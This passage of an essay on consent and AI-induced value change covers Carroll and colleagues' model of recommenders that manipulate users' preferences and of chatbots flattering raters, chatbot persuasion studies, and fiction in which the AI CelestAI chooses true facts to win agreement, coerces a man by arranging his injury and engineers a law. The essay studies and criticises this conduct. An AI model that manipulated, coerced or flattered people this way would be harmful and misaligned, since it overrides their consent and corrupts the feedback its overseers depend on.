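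Prime Intellect finds Caroline's argument almost convincing. It weighs any action by dividing the expected impact of acting by that of not acting, and has to act if the ratio falls below 1. While Caroline talks, the ratio for undoing the new world drops from 4.6 to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, which lowers it to 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating the pleasure center of his brain. The ratio drops to 0.999, and the simulated universe collapses.

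In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a later commentary, Williams blamed the AI's design, because its goals are people's immediate desires, with no ethical system behind them. He also considered having AIs rewire people to be happy in an unchanging existence, but doubted that such people would still be human, or even alive. He had known expert card counters who could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He concluded that people enjoy completing a task because it changes them.

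If Williams is right, even an honest helper can't avoid changing v0. A woman who has swum the Channel will want something else, perhaps partly because the swim changed her. Under the present-values rule, this can't count as growth, because her old ambition remains the standard for judging her life. A better rule would have to allow changes that come from getting what one wanted and forbid those a helper makes because they are easier than satisfying the original preference. Derek's case shows that even this wouldn't be enough, since he got what he wanted and was worse off.

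### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues worked out what happens when a designer wrongly assumes that preferences stay the same. They began with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step, and each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. In their version, an action can also change the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. To add up the rewards, the designer has to decide which reward function to use at each step.

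In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him one. But that turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the AI gains 100 points for each further theory. If the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, its total returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If it scores everything by what Bob thinks at the end, converting him raises its score even with a single step. If it uses his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he recovered.

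The example also compares scores across different values. If a converted Bob gave each conspiracy theory 10 points instead of 100, converting him would give the AI a higher total score at the twelfth step. Rescaling delays the conversion here but doesn't prevent it. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no way back from the second to the first. An AI that adds up rewards as the person feels them will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and can get a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it.

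Making the AI plan only a short way ahead would prevent some slow manipulation, but it would also make the AI ignore the long-term harm its influence does. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the site less later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will keep serving it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already resemble these cases. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Developers train many chatbots by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the ones they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get more reward by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Researchers have documented such flattery in language models, and Carroll and colleagues cite it, along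 with clickbait, as the kind of influence their model would predict. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, and flattery could have other causes. The toy examples prove that a way of scoring can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating a person's values as just another fact about the world, covered by a single reward function, hides the decision about which values to score by. The function might score each moment by the values the person holds at that moment, which is how Bob became a conspiracy theorist. If it uses a different rule, someone still has to choose that rule.

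They compared eight ways of scoring and found that each one either could lead to unwanted influence or was too cautious to be much use. One uses the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This would let the boy with the diggers grow up, but if he would have grown up cruel, the AI would satisfy his cruel preferences. Another allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

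Oddly, that last test rules out both giving the swimmer the easy ambition and training her. The helper can't give her the easy ambition, because her present values rank that far below being left alone. It can't train her either, even though she wants the training, because a woman with the easy ambition would rather be left alone (35) than be trained (30). No such woman exists. Her preference blocks the training only because the helper could create her, so a helper with more ways of changing people is allowed to do less for them.

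None of the eight is a consent rule. Consent and endorsement are both judgements about a change from one reward function to another. In the model, a person's reward function scores what the AI does but can't directly score such a change, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

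### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The model shows why an AI might want to change people, but not whether it could. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading language models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Participants in experiments like this have agreed to the conversation, but an AI that wanted to change people without their consent would have to work persuasion into conversations about something else.

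Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion by chatbots. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

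Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may not have changed any votes.

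The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received the argument shifted their views by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and when the subject came up, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

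The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas some of the covert group had not heard the argument for weeks. Among people who had given the covert chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The effect of an open conversation can also last. In an earlier test on the same platform, participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

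The consent rule, which requires an AI to ask before changing anyone, rules out covert influence, but on this evidence open argument is much more powerful. An AI that could get people to talk would therefore lose little by giving up secrecy. Velez and colleagues think getting people to talk is the main obstacle in real life, because users seldom raise politics and a chatbot that keeps raising it may drive them away. Even the covert version made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. CelestAI doesn't have this difficulty, because its players come to the game for conversation and few want to leave.

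Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from replacing what they want most in life. The swimmer cares much more about swimming the Channel than most voters care about basic income, so 20 percent is probably far too high an estimate of the chance of talking her out of it in one conversation. But even with a 1 percent chance, asking would raise the helper's expected score from 60 to 60.35.

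## Consent given to someone who can predict and persuade you

If an AI keeps asking people until they agree, many of them eventually will. Whether their agreement permits the AI to do anything depends on how they came to give it. Medical rules on consent, which are among the most developed, generally treat a patient's consent to an operation as valid only if the patient is competent to decide, knows enough about the operation and agrees voluntarily.

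### Competence, information and voluntariness

Competence depends on the decision. Someone may be able to choose lunch but not to sell a house. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Lars was drunk when he agreed to emigrate, so he could hardly weigh the relevant information.

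CelestAI could wait until Lars was sober, but even a sober adult would be badly overmatched by someone who can predict everything they will say. Tests of competence measure whether a person can handle the decision, and they aren't designed for dealing with someone who has that ability. In Iceman's story, CelestAI can give people better memories and more intelligence, which might make them good judges of whether to emigrate, but it does this only after they have emigrated.

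The second condition is information, which CelestAI's rules don't require. CelestAI leaves out a great deal. Doctors do too, since nobody could listen to everything a doctor knows, but British courts expect them to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. By that standard, CelestAI should tell people that it will alter whom they find attractive, and that it plans to take the Earth apart once the last human has gone. It is unusually well placed to meet the standard because it can predict which fact would change a particular person's mind, but it uses the same ability to decide what not to mention.

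Voluntariness is harder to judge. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI gains enough influence over the world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, however reluctant they were at first. Their agreement is then mostly evidence of CelestAI's skill at arranging events. But parents, teachers and advertisers also arrange people's circumstances, and people can still make voluntary choices after dealing with them. To say where CelestAI goes wrong, we need to distinguish between kinds of influence.

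### True statements chosen for their effect

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. A mugger coerces by making refusal too dangerous, while a good lawyer persuades by giving reasons. Manipulation is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) first describes it as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, but a good argument does this too.

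The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes ways Irving could manipulate Tonya into doing X after he has failed to convince her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He could charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes X seem more appropriate than it is. CelestAI uses charm constantly. It appears as a kindly princess because people would otherwise find it very hard to be comfortable with it, and when someone questions its friendship, it replies that a friendship can have a purpose and still be real. It also hands out badges and keeps high-score boards, which appeal to people's liking for numbers that go up.

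Some philosophers say such tactics are manipulative because they bypass a person's reasoning, others because they trick the person into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and others because they apply pressure short of force. An asker who says only true things can still trick people by misleading them about how it chose the facts.

Suppose thousands of facts bear on whether a woman would be better off emigrating. If she would be, 60 percent of them favour going, and if she wouldn't be, 40 percent do. She starts at 50 percent and hears ten facts, all true and all in favour. If someone had drawn them at random, ten favourable facts would be (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as likely if emigrating were good for her, and she should now be 98 percent sure that it is. But CelestAI chose the facts, and it could have found ten favourable ones in either case, so together they aren't evidence either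 way and she should still be at 50 percent. If she takes CelestAI for a neutral source, she will be misled into being 98 percent sure, even though everything it told her was true.

Warning her about the selection would not remove every worry. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the Lady 3rd asks Akon to think quickly because Babyeater children are dying in agony while he does. This is true and relevant to the decision, but it also hurries a tired man who is negotiating with someone who thinks much faster than he does. They speak through the sixteenth version of a translator that has become steadily easier on his brain. One reader suspected that the aliens' live video and well-aimed speeches had more or less hacked Akon's mind. Yet the Lady 3rd would have misled him if she had kept quiet about the children.

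Making a true and relevant statement isn't manipulation just because the speaker knows it will work. A good teacher often knows which example will make a pupil understand. But the philosopher Moti Gorin has argued that people can manipulate others even with good reasons, if they pick those reasons without caring whether they are good. The teacher would drop an example that turned out to be wrong, whereas CelestAI chooses arguments by whether they work. It persuades David with a bleak account of college dating. The account serves CelestAI's purposes as long as it convinces David, and readers never learn whether it is accurate.

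By Gorin's test, an asker who says only true things is still a manipulator if it selects them purely because they will produce a yes. An asker who selects the considerations that ought to matter to the listener is persuading, even if it can predict the result with certainty. Both might say exactly the same words. Iceman, commenting on Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, agreed it was fair to criticize the original story for having CelestAI talk to everyone in much the same way, "when of course she would" adapt to each of them. A sympathetic teacher would adapt too, so the listener can't tell from the tailoring whether the asker is manipulating or persuading.

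### Choosing a life nobody can imagine beforehand

Even an honest asker would have trouble explaining what life as a pony is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her terms, as explained in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Transformative Experience*, an experience transforms people epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way, as a first taste of durian, a strong-smelling fruit, does. It transforms them personally if it changes their core preferences and values. Becoming a parent does both, and emigrating to Equestria would too.

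Paul starts from the usual advice to choose the option with the highest expected value. People deciding how to live want to value each outcome by imagining what that life would be like for them. They can't do this for a life that differs too much from any they have known, and the person who ends up living it may care about different things. Paul (2019) gives the example of an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Someone deciding whether to accept can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces part of the idea to earlier work by Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who held that big decisions usually can't be assessed rationally because they transform the person who makes them.

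Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) reviews the large debate that the book started. One common reply is that people can choose rationally without imagining anything, by looking at how the choice has turned out for others. Suppose 70 percent of emigrants rate their new lives at 90 out of 100 and the rest rate them at 20. The expected rating is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, so someone who rates life on Earth at 60 has a reason to go. Paul answers that people who decide by such figures alone let statistics about strangers determine one of the most personal decisions of their lives.

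The reply from statistics works better for parenthood than for Equestria. Parents disagree with each other in public, and some say they regret having children. CelestAI alters every emigrant's mind during uploading, and people on Earth can talk to emigrants only through CelestAI.

Statistics also don't settle whose values should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people making such choices should give some weight to their present values and some to their future ones. Take the Channel swimmer again. Her life would score 10 by her present values and 95 by her new ones if a helper replaced her ambition, and 60 by unchanged values if it trained her. Giving her future values a weight of w, and assuming that all the scores are on one scale, she should accept the replacement if

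10(1 − w) + 95w > 60,

which means w must be above about 0.59. She could reasonably refuse at equal weights. But if she weighted each set of values by how long she would hold it, and she was going to live for millions of years, her present values would count for almost nothing and she should accept practically any change that she would enjoy afterwards.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. Dracula's guest should then ask, "Do I want to find out who I would become?" and could rationally answer either way. People can consent to such a choice, just as explorers can consent to journeys they can't picture, if they know how little they know. But CelestAI knows roughly how each person will feel afterwards. Someone who can't imagine the result has to rely completely on CelestAI's description, so leaving things out does more damage than it would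 in a choice between two familiar jobs.

### Refusing after everyone else has gone

Each person who emigrates also makes refusing harder for those who remain. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of process in 1978. In a village of 100 people, for example, one person might want to leave whatever happens, another might leave once one person had gone, another once two had gone, and so on up to the last, who would leave only after the other 99 had. The first departure would prompt the second, and so on until the village was empty. Everyone would have chosen freely, although 99 of the 100 would have preferred to stay if the others had.

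A small change in one villager's threshold can change the result. If the second villager would leave only after two others had gone, the first would leave alone and the other 99 would stay. An asker that can predict everyone's threshold therefore needs to persuade only the second villager, and it could honestly say that it never pressured the rest.

Defoloce's *Always Say No*, a fan story set in Iceman's world, takes place near the end of such a process. About 55,000 humans are left on Earth, and CelestAI expects about 50,000 by the end of the year. Greg, a former American soldier, works for CelestAI, escorting people who want to upload but can't reach a center by themselves. He has turned down every invitation to upload. Equestria seems to him like an amusement park where nothing he does would matter, whereas on Earth he can still save people.

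CelestAI tries to undermine that reason in several ways. It tells Greg that his parents, who have emigrated, ask every day how much longer he will stay away. It lets him watch them talk about him, but he thinks the conversation is faked because the timing is too convenient. It refuses to upload a child unless he goes with her, though he makes it back down. Once it has built robots that can do his job, it tells him that it no longer needs him. It then tries to have him catch a deadly strain of influenza on a rescue. When that fails, it lets an explosion take an arm, part of a leg and the sight of one eye, so that he must upload or bleed to death. A robot pony offers to upload him, and he ends up in Equestria.

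Some of this would be acceptable from a human. Greg's parents may really miss him, and a friend could tell him so. An employer can also stop giving someone work. Using the child is coercion, because CelestAI threatens to withhold help that it could easily give. It wants to upload her anyway, which may be why it gives in.

The explosion is less straightforward, because CelestAI had repeatedly warned Greg that this last mission would kill him, and he went anyway. But he agreed to a dangerous rescue without knowing that CelestAI planned to use his injury to make him emigrate. Consent given to save one's own life is usually valid, so a surgeon can rely on the consent of a pedestrian who has been hit by a car. A surgeon who saw the car coming and kept quiet in order to get a patient could not rely on it, and CelestAI is in that position with Greg.

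The same reasoning applies to the village. A shopkeeper whose neighbours have all moved to the city may have no good reason to stay, but nobody has wronged him, and he can validly sell his shop. He would have a complaint if the buyer had quietly paid the neighbours to leave. CelestAI resembles that buyer, since it invites everyone and knows how each departure will affect those who remain. Its rules don't take any of this into account. It tells Greg that for its purposes "intent and consent need not be congruent", so saying the words counts as consent even when the person doesn't mean them.

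### Approval from the person after the change

Greg bursts into tears over his first decent breakfast in years, which shows how much he had been suffering. If he then said that CelestAI was right to bring him, his gratitude might seem to make up for what was wrong with his consent.

In ordinary life, gratitude can be good evidence that someone was helped. Suppose adults whose childhood piano lessons did them good thank their parents 90 percent of the time, and those whose lessons did them no good do so 30 percent of the time. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that a pianist's lessons did her good should become 75 percent confident after hearing her thank her parents. But suppose an AI rewrites a man so that he approves of having been rewritten. If the procedure works, he will approve whether the change was good or terrible, so an observer who was 50 percent confident that it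 was good should remain so after hearing his approval.

Treating his approval as a justification also leads to a contradiction. An AI could turn a monk into a gambler who is glad of the change, then turn him back into a monk who is glad of that change too. If later approval showed that a change was an improvement, each life would be better than the other.

Even reliable approval would come too late to be consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused has wronged the patient. The patient may be thankful a year later and decide not to complain, but forgiving the surgeon would still imply that the surgeon did something wrong. A helper can't avoid this problem by predicting the approval, because the prediction is no better as evidence than the approval would be.

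The altered person's opinion still matters in other ways. If he regrets the change despite a procedure meant to make him like it, his regret is strong evidence that something went wrong. His approval is more informative if it draws on values that the AI left alone. Greg seems to have kept his concern for other people, so if that concern led him to conclude that nobody on Earth had still needed him, his view would deserve some weight. It would deserve less if CelestAI had also chosen which facts reached him.

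The altered person also has a claim to be left as he is. Lars agreed to a change that made him enjoy being a pony, and he doesn't want his old tastes restored. His agreement was wrongly obtained, but that doesn't give anyone permission to alter him again against his will.

### One man's answer for a species

Akon has to answer for people who have not heard the question. He wants to hand the decision to a vote, a committee or a market, but his job is to decide alone. He will lose his post and the savings of a 120-year career if he makes an indefensible mistake. That makes him accountable to his employers for running a ship, but it does not authorize him to speak for humanity. He tells the Lady 3rd that other humans may decide differently, and refers to a later meeting with humanity's representatives as though he were not one of them.

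The Lady 3rd asks Akon whether he is an exceptional case of a human decision-maker. "Not... particularly," he says, and she answers that his choice is therefore "strongly indicative" of what others will choose. Her inference has some statistical basis. If she initially considered every rate of acceptance equally likely, a single yes from a randomly chosen human would make it 75 percent likely that most humans would accept. But she should then also expect about a third of humans to refuse. Her other evidence about human minds may justify more confidence. In the Normal Ending, though, many of Akon's crew kill themselves over the terms.

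Even a perfect prediction that someone would consent does not give the predictor permission to act. A bank that knows for certain a customer would sign for a loan must still get the signature before charging interest. Consent gives someone a right they did not have before, and a person who would consent has not given that right until they do. Asking also leaves the person free to set conditions or change their mind. For similar reasons, a country can't replace its elections with very accurate polls.

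People rely on predictions when they can't ask for consent. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger because nearly everyone would want the operation. But the humans are conscious, and the Superhappies have time to ask many of them because they plan to deal with the Babyeaters first.

Even with proper authority, one person may not be able to accept on everyone's behalf. A majority can bind a minority over taxes or borders, partly because everyone has to live under the same arrangement. But the Superhappies could change human minds one at a time, and one reader proposed letting members of all three species choose whatever combination of changes they liked. The Lady 3rd would object that this leaves the children of refusers in pain. That may be a reason to change people without their consent, but it doesn't mean the refusers have consented.

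The crew in the True Ending is open to the same criticism. By destroying Huygens, it refuses the offer for everyone, including humans who would gladly have given up pain. Refusing for other people is usually easier to defend than accepting for them because they can still say yes later, but the crew makes that impossible.

### Whether stricter rules would hold

The Eldraeverse says of Iceman's story that a better superintelligence would have "rather tighter consent rules", but doesn't list them. Human institutions already use several consent rules that might help, though they designed them for salespeople and doctors, who can't plan around them nearly as well as a superintelligence could.

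A waiting period protects people from a passing mood. Suppose a woman would agree to emigrate on 5 percent of days. An asker who can predict her moods only has to choose one of those days. If she must say yes on two dates that someone else draws at random, months apart, the chance that she agrees both times falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, assuming that her moods on the two dates are independent. This stops the asker from exploiting her moods by choosing the day, but it doesn't stop an asker who spends a year making her life worse, until she would agree on 95 percent of days. She would then say yes on both dates about 90 percent of the time.

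Independent advisers could notice what was happening to her, but CelestAI can persuade advisers too. If it had a 90 percent chance of winning over each of three advisers, and they decided separately, all three would approve 73 percent of the time. In *Three Worlds Collide*, the ship's Confessor is an adviser of this kind. Shortly before the Superhappies make their offer, he signals to another officer that Akon is still sane. He is right, but Akon's sanity doesn't show whether anyone is steering him. The Confessor can stop Akon only by breaking his own rules. An adviser as capable as CelestAI might do better, but someone would first have to build it and make sure it could be trusted.

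A successfully altered person won't want to use a right to reverse the change. The rule would have to restore everyone automatically after, say, a month and let the restored person decide, remembering both lives. This is probably the most useful of the four rules, because the change no longer makes the person judging it approve of it. But at the end of the month, somebody will have to restore a person who is begging to stay as they are, because they agreed to it earlier. CelestAI could also make the trial month far more delightful than the centuries after it.

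Finally, a rule could limit persuasion. CelestAI might have to make its offer only once, using a standard text written by people, and tell each person the true fact most likely to make them refuse. This would stop it from tailoring its arguments, though people would still have to trust it to pick the right fact. But Greg gave in because CelestAI made him choose between emigrating and dying, not because of an argument. The rule would therefore have to cover everything CelestAI does that might affect a person's answer, which is nearly everything for an AI that influences the whole economy.

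CelestAI might also change the rules. In *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, another fan story in Iceman's setting, CelestAI leaks the location of one of its older server farms to an anti-AI group. The group destroys the servers, apparently killing a great many people, and public sympathy helps CelestAI gain support for a law it wants.

A designer could instead try to remove the AI's reason for getting around the rules, by scoring it so that it gains nothing when someone agrees to change. In the Channel swimmer's case, the helper would get 60 points whether she kept her ambition or asked for a new one. It would then have no reason to nag her or spoil her training, and could wait for her to raise the subject. But the two scores would have to be exactly equal. If a new ambition were worth 61 points, a patient enough helper would go back to spoiling her training, and if it were worth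 59, the helper would try to talk her out of changes she might have good reasons to want.

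## Reasons to keep the values one has now

Even if a helper gained nothing from people's agreement, they would still have to decide whether to accept a change to their values. One reason to refuse is that people need to keep valuing their goals in order to act on them. A woman who wants to swim the Channel won't get up to train if she stops wanting to swim it. Akon is unusually careful about his values in Chapter 4 of *Three Worlds Collide*. He is exhausted and has to think clearly, but he doesn't dare take caffeine because it might reorder his priorities.

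### The instrumental argument

Suppose the swimmer can keep her present values, v0, or exchange them for others, v1, and nothing else about her would change. With v0 she would bring about some world w0, and with v1 some world w1. If she chooses well, w0 is the best world she can reach by her present values, so

u(w0; v0) ≥ u(w1; v0).

When a person judges by her current values, changing them can't make things better, and it makes things worse if it leads her to give up something she cares about. This argument is instrumental because it treats keeping her values as a means of satisfying them. A torturer has the same reason to keep his values, so the argument doesn't show that the values are good.

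The argument fails if someone pays her enough to change, or if other people would treat her better for having different values. It also fails if she already wishes she wanted something else, as a man with a violent temper may wish he cared less about insults.

The usual example on LessWrong is a pill that would turn Gandhi into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him kill them, so he refuses it even for $1 million. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander offers him $1 million to take a weaker pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1 percent. A Gandhi who is 99 percent as reluctant is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and he can give the money to charity, so he accepts. He can then take the same pill again for another $1 million.

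Alexander supposes that Gandhi would like to stop after five pills, because 95 percent is the lowest level at which he can be certain of still acting as a pacifist. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 percent, and he wouldn't much mind 90. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points less pacifist than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is rampaging through Delhi.

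Some invented figures show how he gets there. Suppose each Gandhi counts a drop of d points below his own level as a loss of d²/10, in millions of dollars, so that small drops hardly matter and large ones matter a great deal. His net gain from d pills is then d − d²/10, which peaks at $2.5 million with five pills. The original Gandhi would refuse a sixth, which pays $1 million and costs him $1.1 million. The Gandhi at 95 percent measures from his own level, so the same pill costs him only $100,000. He takes five more, and so does his successor at 90. Each of the three thinks he has gained $2.5 million, but by the original Gandhi's valuation, the 15 pills leave him $7.5 million worse off.

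Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a line that a person sets in advance and commits to defending. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on one conspicuous point when many would do. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. After five pills, he would still have to value those possessions at more than $2.5 million, since that is what he would gain by continuing.

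Emigrants to Equestria face a similar slippery slope. They can ask CelestAI for one alteration after another, and each needs only the consent of the pony they have become by then. To stop the slide, newcomers would have to set a limit before they asked for any alteration, and CelestAI would have to enforce it even after they stopped wanting it.

### Losing a single value

The slide matters more if losing one value can remove most of what makes life good, as Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom and replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feelings of discovery and friendship but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third, which Yudkowsky wasn't sure was possible, makes real discoveries but doesn't value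 conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

How much a future loses by lacking one value depends on how values combine. Suppose a future gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for novelty, contact with reality and conscious enjoyment. If its worth is the average of the three scores, a future without novelty can still be two-thirds as good as the best one, but if its worth is their product, that future is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples fit the product better, though he says that not every loss would ruin everything.

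Yudkowsky also thought that nobody would repair the loss of boredom, because a mind without it has no reason to want it back. He argued that an intelligent being can learn without boredom, since it needs only enough curiosity to find a good option and can then repeat that option forever. Evolution happened to give humans a wish for novelty for its own sake.

Iceman's emigrants can have CelestAI remove their boredom, which comes close to Yudkowsky's first example. A pony without boredom might spend a million years on one perfect afternoon and never complain. Losing pain is a less convincing example, since the Superhappies have lost it and still search the stars for love. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways for values to be slightly different. Deleting boredom altogether may be a disaster, but that is weak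 evidence that becoming a little more patient would be one too.

### Growing up and moral progress

Hardly anyone has the values they had at six, and few adults wish someone had prevented the change. Societies' values change too, and most people now think abolishing slavery was an improvement. A rule against all changes in values would have kept people enslaved, and some of its appeal may come from just a preference for the familiar.

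Yudkowsky doesn't support such a rule. In *Value is Fragile*, he looks forward to a future full of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he thinks that a change is an improvement only by some standard, and that the only standard humans have is already in their brains. People abandoned slavery because they cared about suffering and fairness, and came to see that slavery conflicted with both. On this view, moral progress doesn't contradict the instrumental argument, because people give up one value to satisfy others that matter more to them.

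Robin Hanson doubts that history worked like this. He argues that human values changed mainly through competition, chance and new technology, and will keep changing that way. He asks whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to keep their descendants' values Greek. Carlsmith, in a series of essays on otherness and control, replies that being glad afterwards is a poor test here too, since creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood everything. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preserving it forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

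If the Greeks would instead still have been horrified after full reflection, they had good reason to resist, and people today have the same reason to resist whatever would horrify them. So Hanson's history, if it is correct, shows that values have drifted and that the people whose values won out approve, but it doesn't show that people should let their values drift.

A harder case for the instrumental argument is someone who wants to acquire a value but doesn't yet have the standard for judging it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, so she isn't acting out of love for it. She also wants more than a good mark, because she would think she had failed if she got one and the music still bored her. Callard calls the student's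 reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she only partly grasps. It stands in for the better reason she hopes to have later.

The inequality above assumed that a person's values already score every possible world, but the student's values don't cover string quartets. She suspects they should, and she can try to fill that gap without betraying anything she now cares about.

She also learns something as she changes, whereas Gandhi learns nothing about violence from his pills. She hears more in the music each month, and might decide that quartets are overrated and drop the class. A pill that made her love quartets would work whether or not they were worth loving. But a recruit to a violent sect may also work hard towards values he only half understands, and find each lesson more convincing than the one before. Callard explains how someone can rationally pursue a value they don't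 yet have, but the value they end up with may still be a bad one.

### The Confessor and his descendants

Yudkowsky tests the reader's faith in moral progress in Chapter 4. Alone with Akon, the Confessor takes down his hood and reveals that he is more than five hundred years old, an age reached by fewer than one in a million living humans. He was once a violent thief who sold hard drugs, until the world grew rich enough for charity to reach even him. He asks whether Akon knows that nonconsensual sex was once illegal.

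Akon does know, and thinks life must have been dull. The Confessor then reveals that when "our children legalized rape", the survivors of the old world decided that the future had gone wrong. They still controlled much of the world's capital, and they came close to trying to overthrow the government. Akon takes this for prudery and tries not to smile. The Confessor says the survivors were reacting to a memory of disaster, which no words could explain to Akon. Yudkowsky ends the chapter with a note saying that rape is a crime in real life and that he supports the law.

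The instrumental argument implies that the survivors, if they expected to win, should have gone ahead quickly, while they still had the money. Instead, many became Confessors, who advise but never lead. The Confessor tells Akon that people who remember so much disaster are too cautious to lead, and that "Only youth can Administrate." He evidently cares more about his descendants running their own world than about getting the law he wants. This is consistent with the argument, under which he should act on all his present values, including this one.

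But the Confessor's deference may be a mistake. He remembers what the old law was for, while Akon can't imagine what harm its absence could do. Akon asks how much he lost in the prediction markets by betting on dreadful consequences, and the Confessor doesn't say. A market can settle a bet about the number of suicides, but not one about whether a law is wrong. And a society that no longer counted something as an injury might not think to offer bets on it.

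One reader of *Three Worlds Collide* tried to explain the change by supposing that these people treat their bodies as part of social space. An unwanted advance would then be like an unwanted conversation, and people would avoid anyone who made a habit of it, as they would a bore. Yudkowsky doesn't settle whether this reading is right. If it is, much of the harm has disappeared, and someone from the old world who hated the harm might accept the law on reflection. Otherwise, people are still getting hurt and have lost their protection.

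The Superhappies also propose to change humans into something that many humans would now find horrifying, and the Confessor does not defer to the Superhappies. In the True Ending he stuns Akon to stop the merger, although he had said that nobody should ever let him make decisions for humanity. The obvious difference is that humans made the earlier change themselves, while aliens would make this one.

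A distinction from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in another essay, explains why the source might matter. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, is passing on a standard he also lives under. If he doesn't believe it and teaches it only because his son's belief is useful to him, he is conditioning the boy. Lewis compared the first father to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper. The Lady 3rd is as sincere as the first father, but she would alter people's nerves without having to convince them of anything. The survivors' descendants presumably argued about the law and could have lost the argument. Still, knowing that humans wrote the law would do little to comfort a victim of it.

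The two changes differ less in speed than one might expect, since the Confessor says his own generation's children changed the law. Gandhi's pills show that even gradual change isn't safe unless somebody remembers the starting point and can act on it. Akon's society is lucky to still have people who remember, the equivalent of the original Gandhi. They can comment on each change, but they aren't allowed to hold office.

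Humans could also repeal the law if they wanted to. After the merger they might be able to rebuild their capacity for pain, but the Superhappies would probably stop them because they couldn't bear to watch a human child suffer. This difference is real but limited, because people who find the old law funny are unlikely to bring it back.

The human change and the merger differ in more than who won. Akon is at ease with the human change because he grew up after it, and a human who grew up after the merger would be at ease with that. But nobody altered the Confessor's mind, so he can still be horrified and say so, while the Superhappies would leave no human who felt as the Pilot does. In another way the human change is worse, because people who lived through it kept their values but lost the law's protection for their bodies.

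### Two people who change themselves

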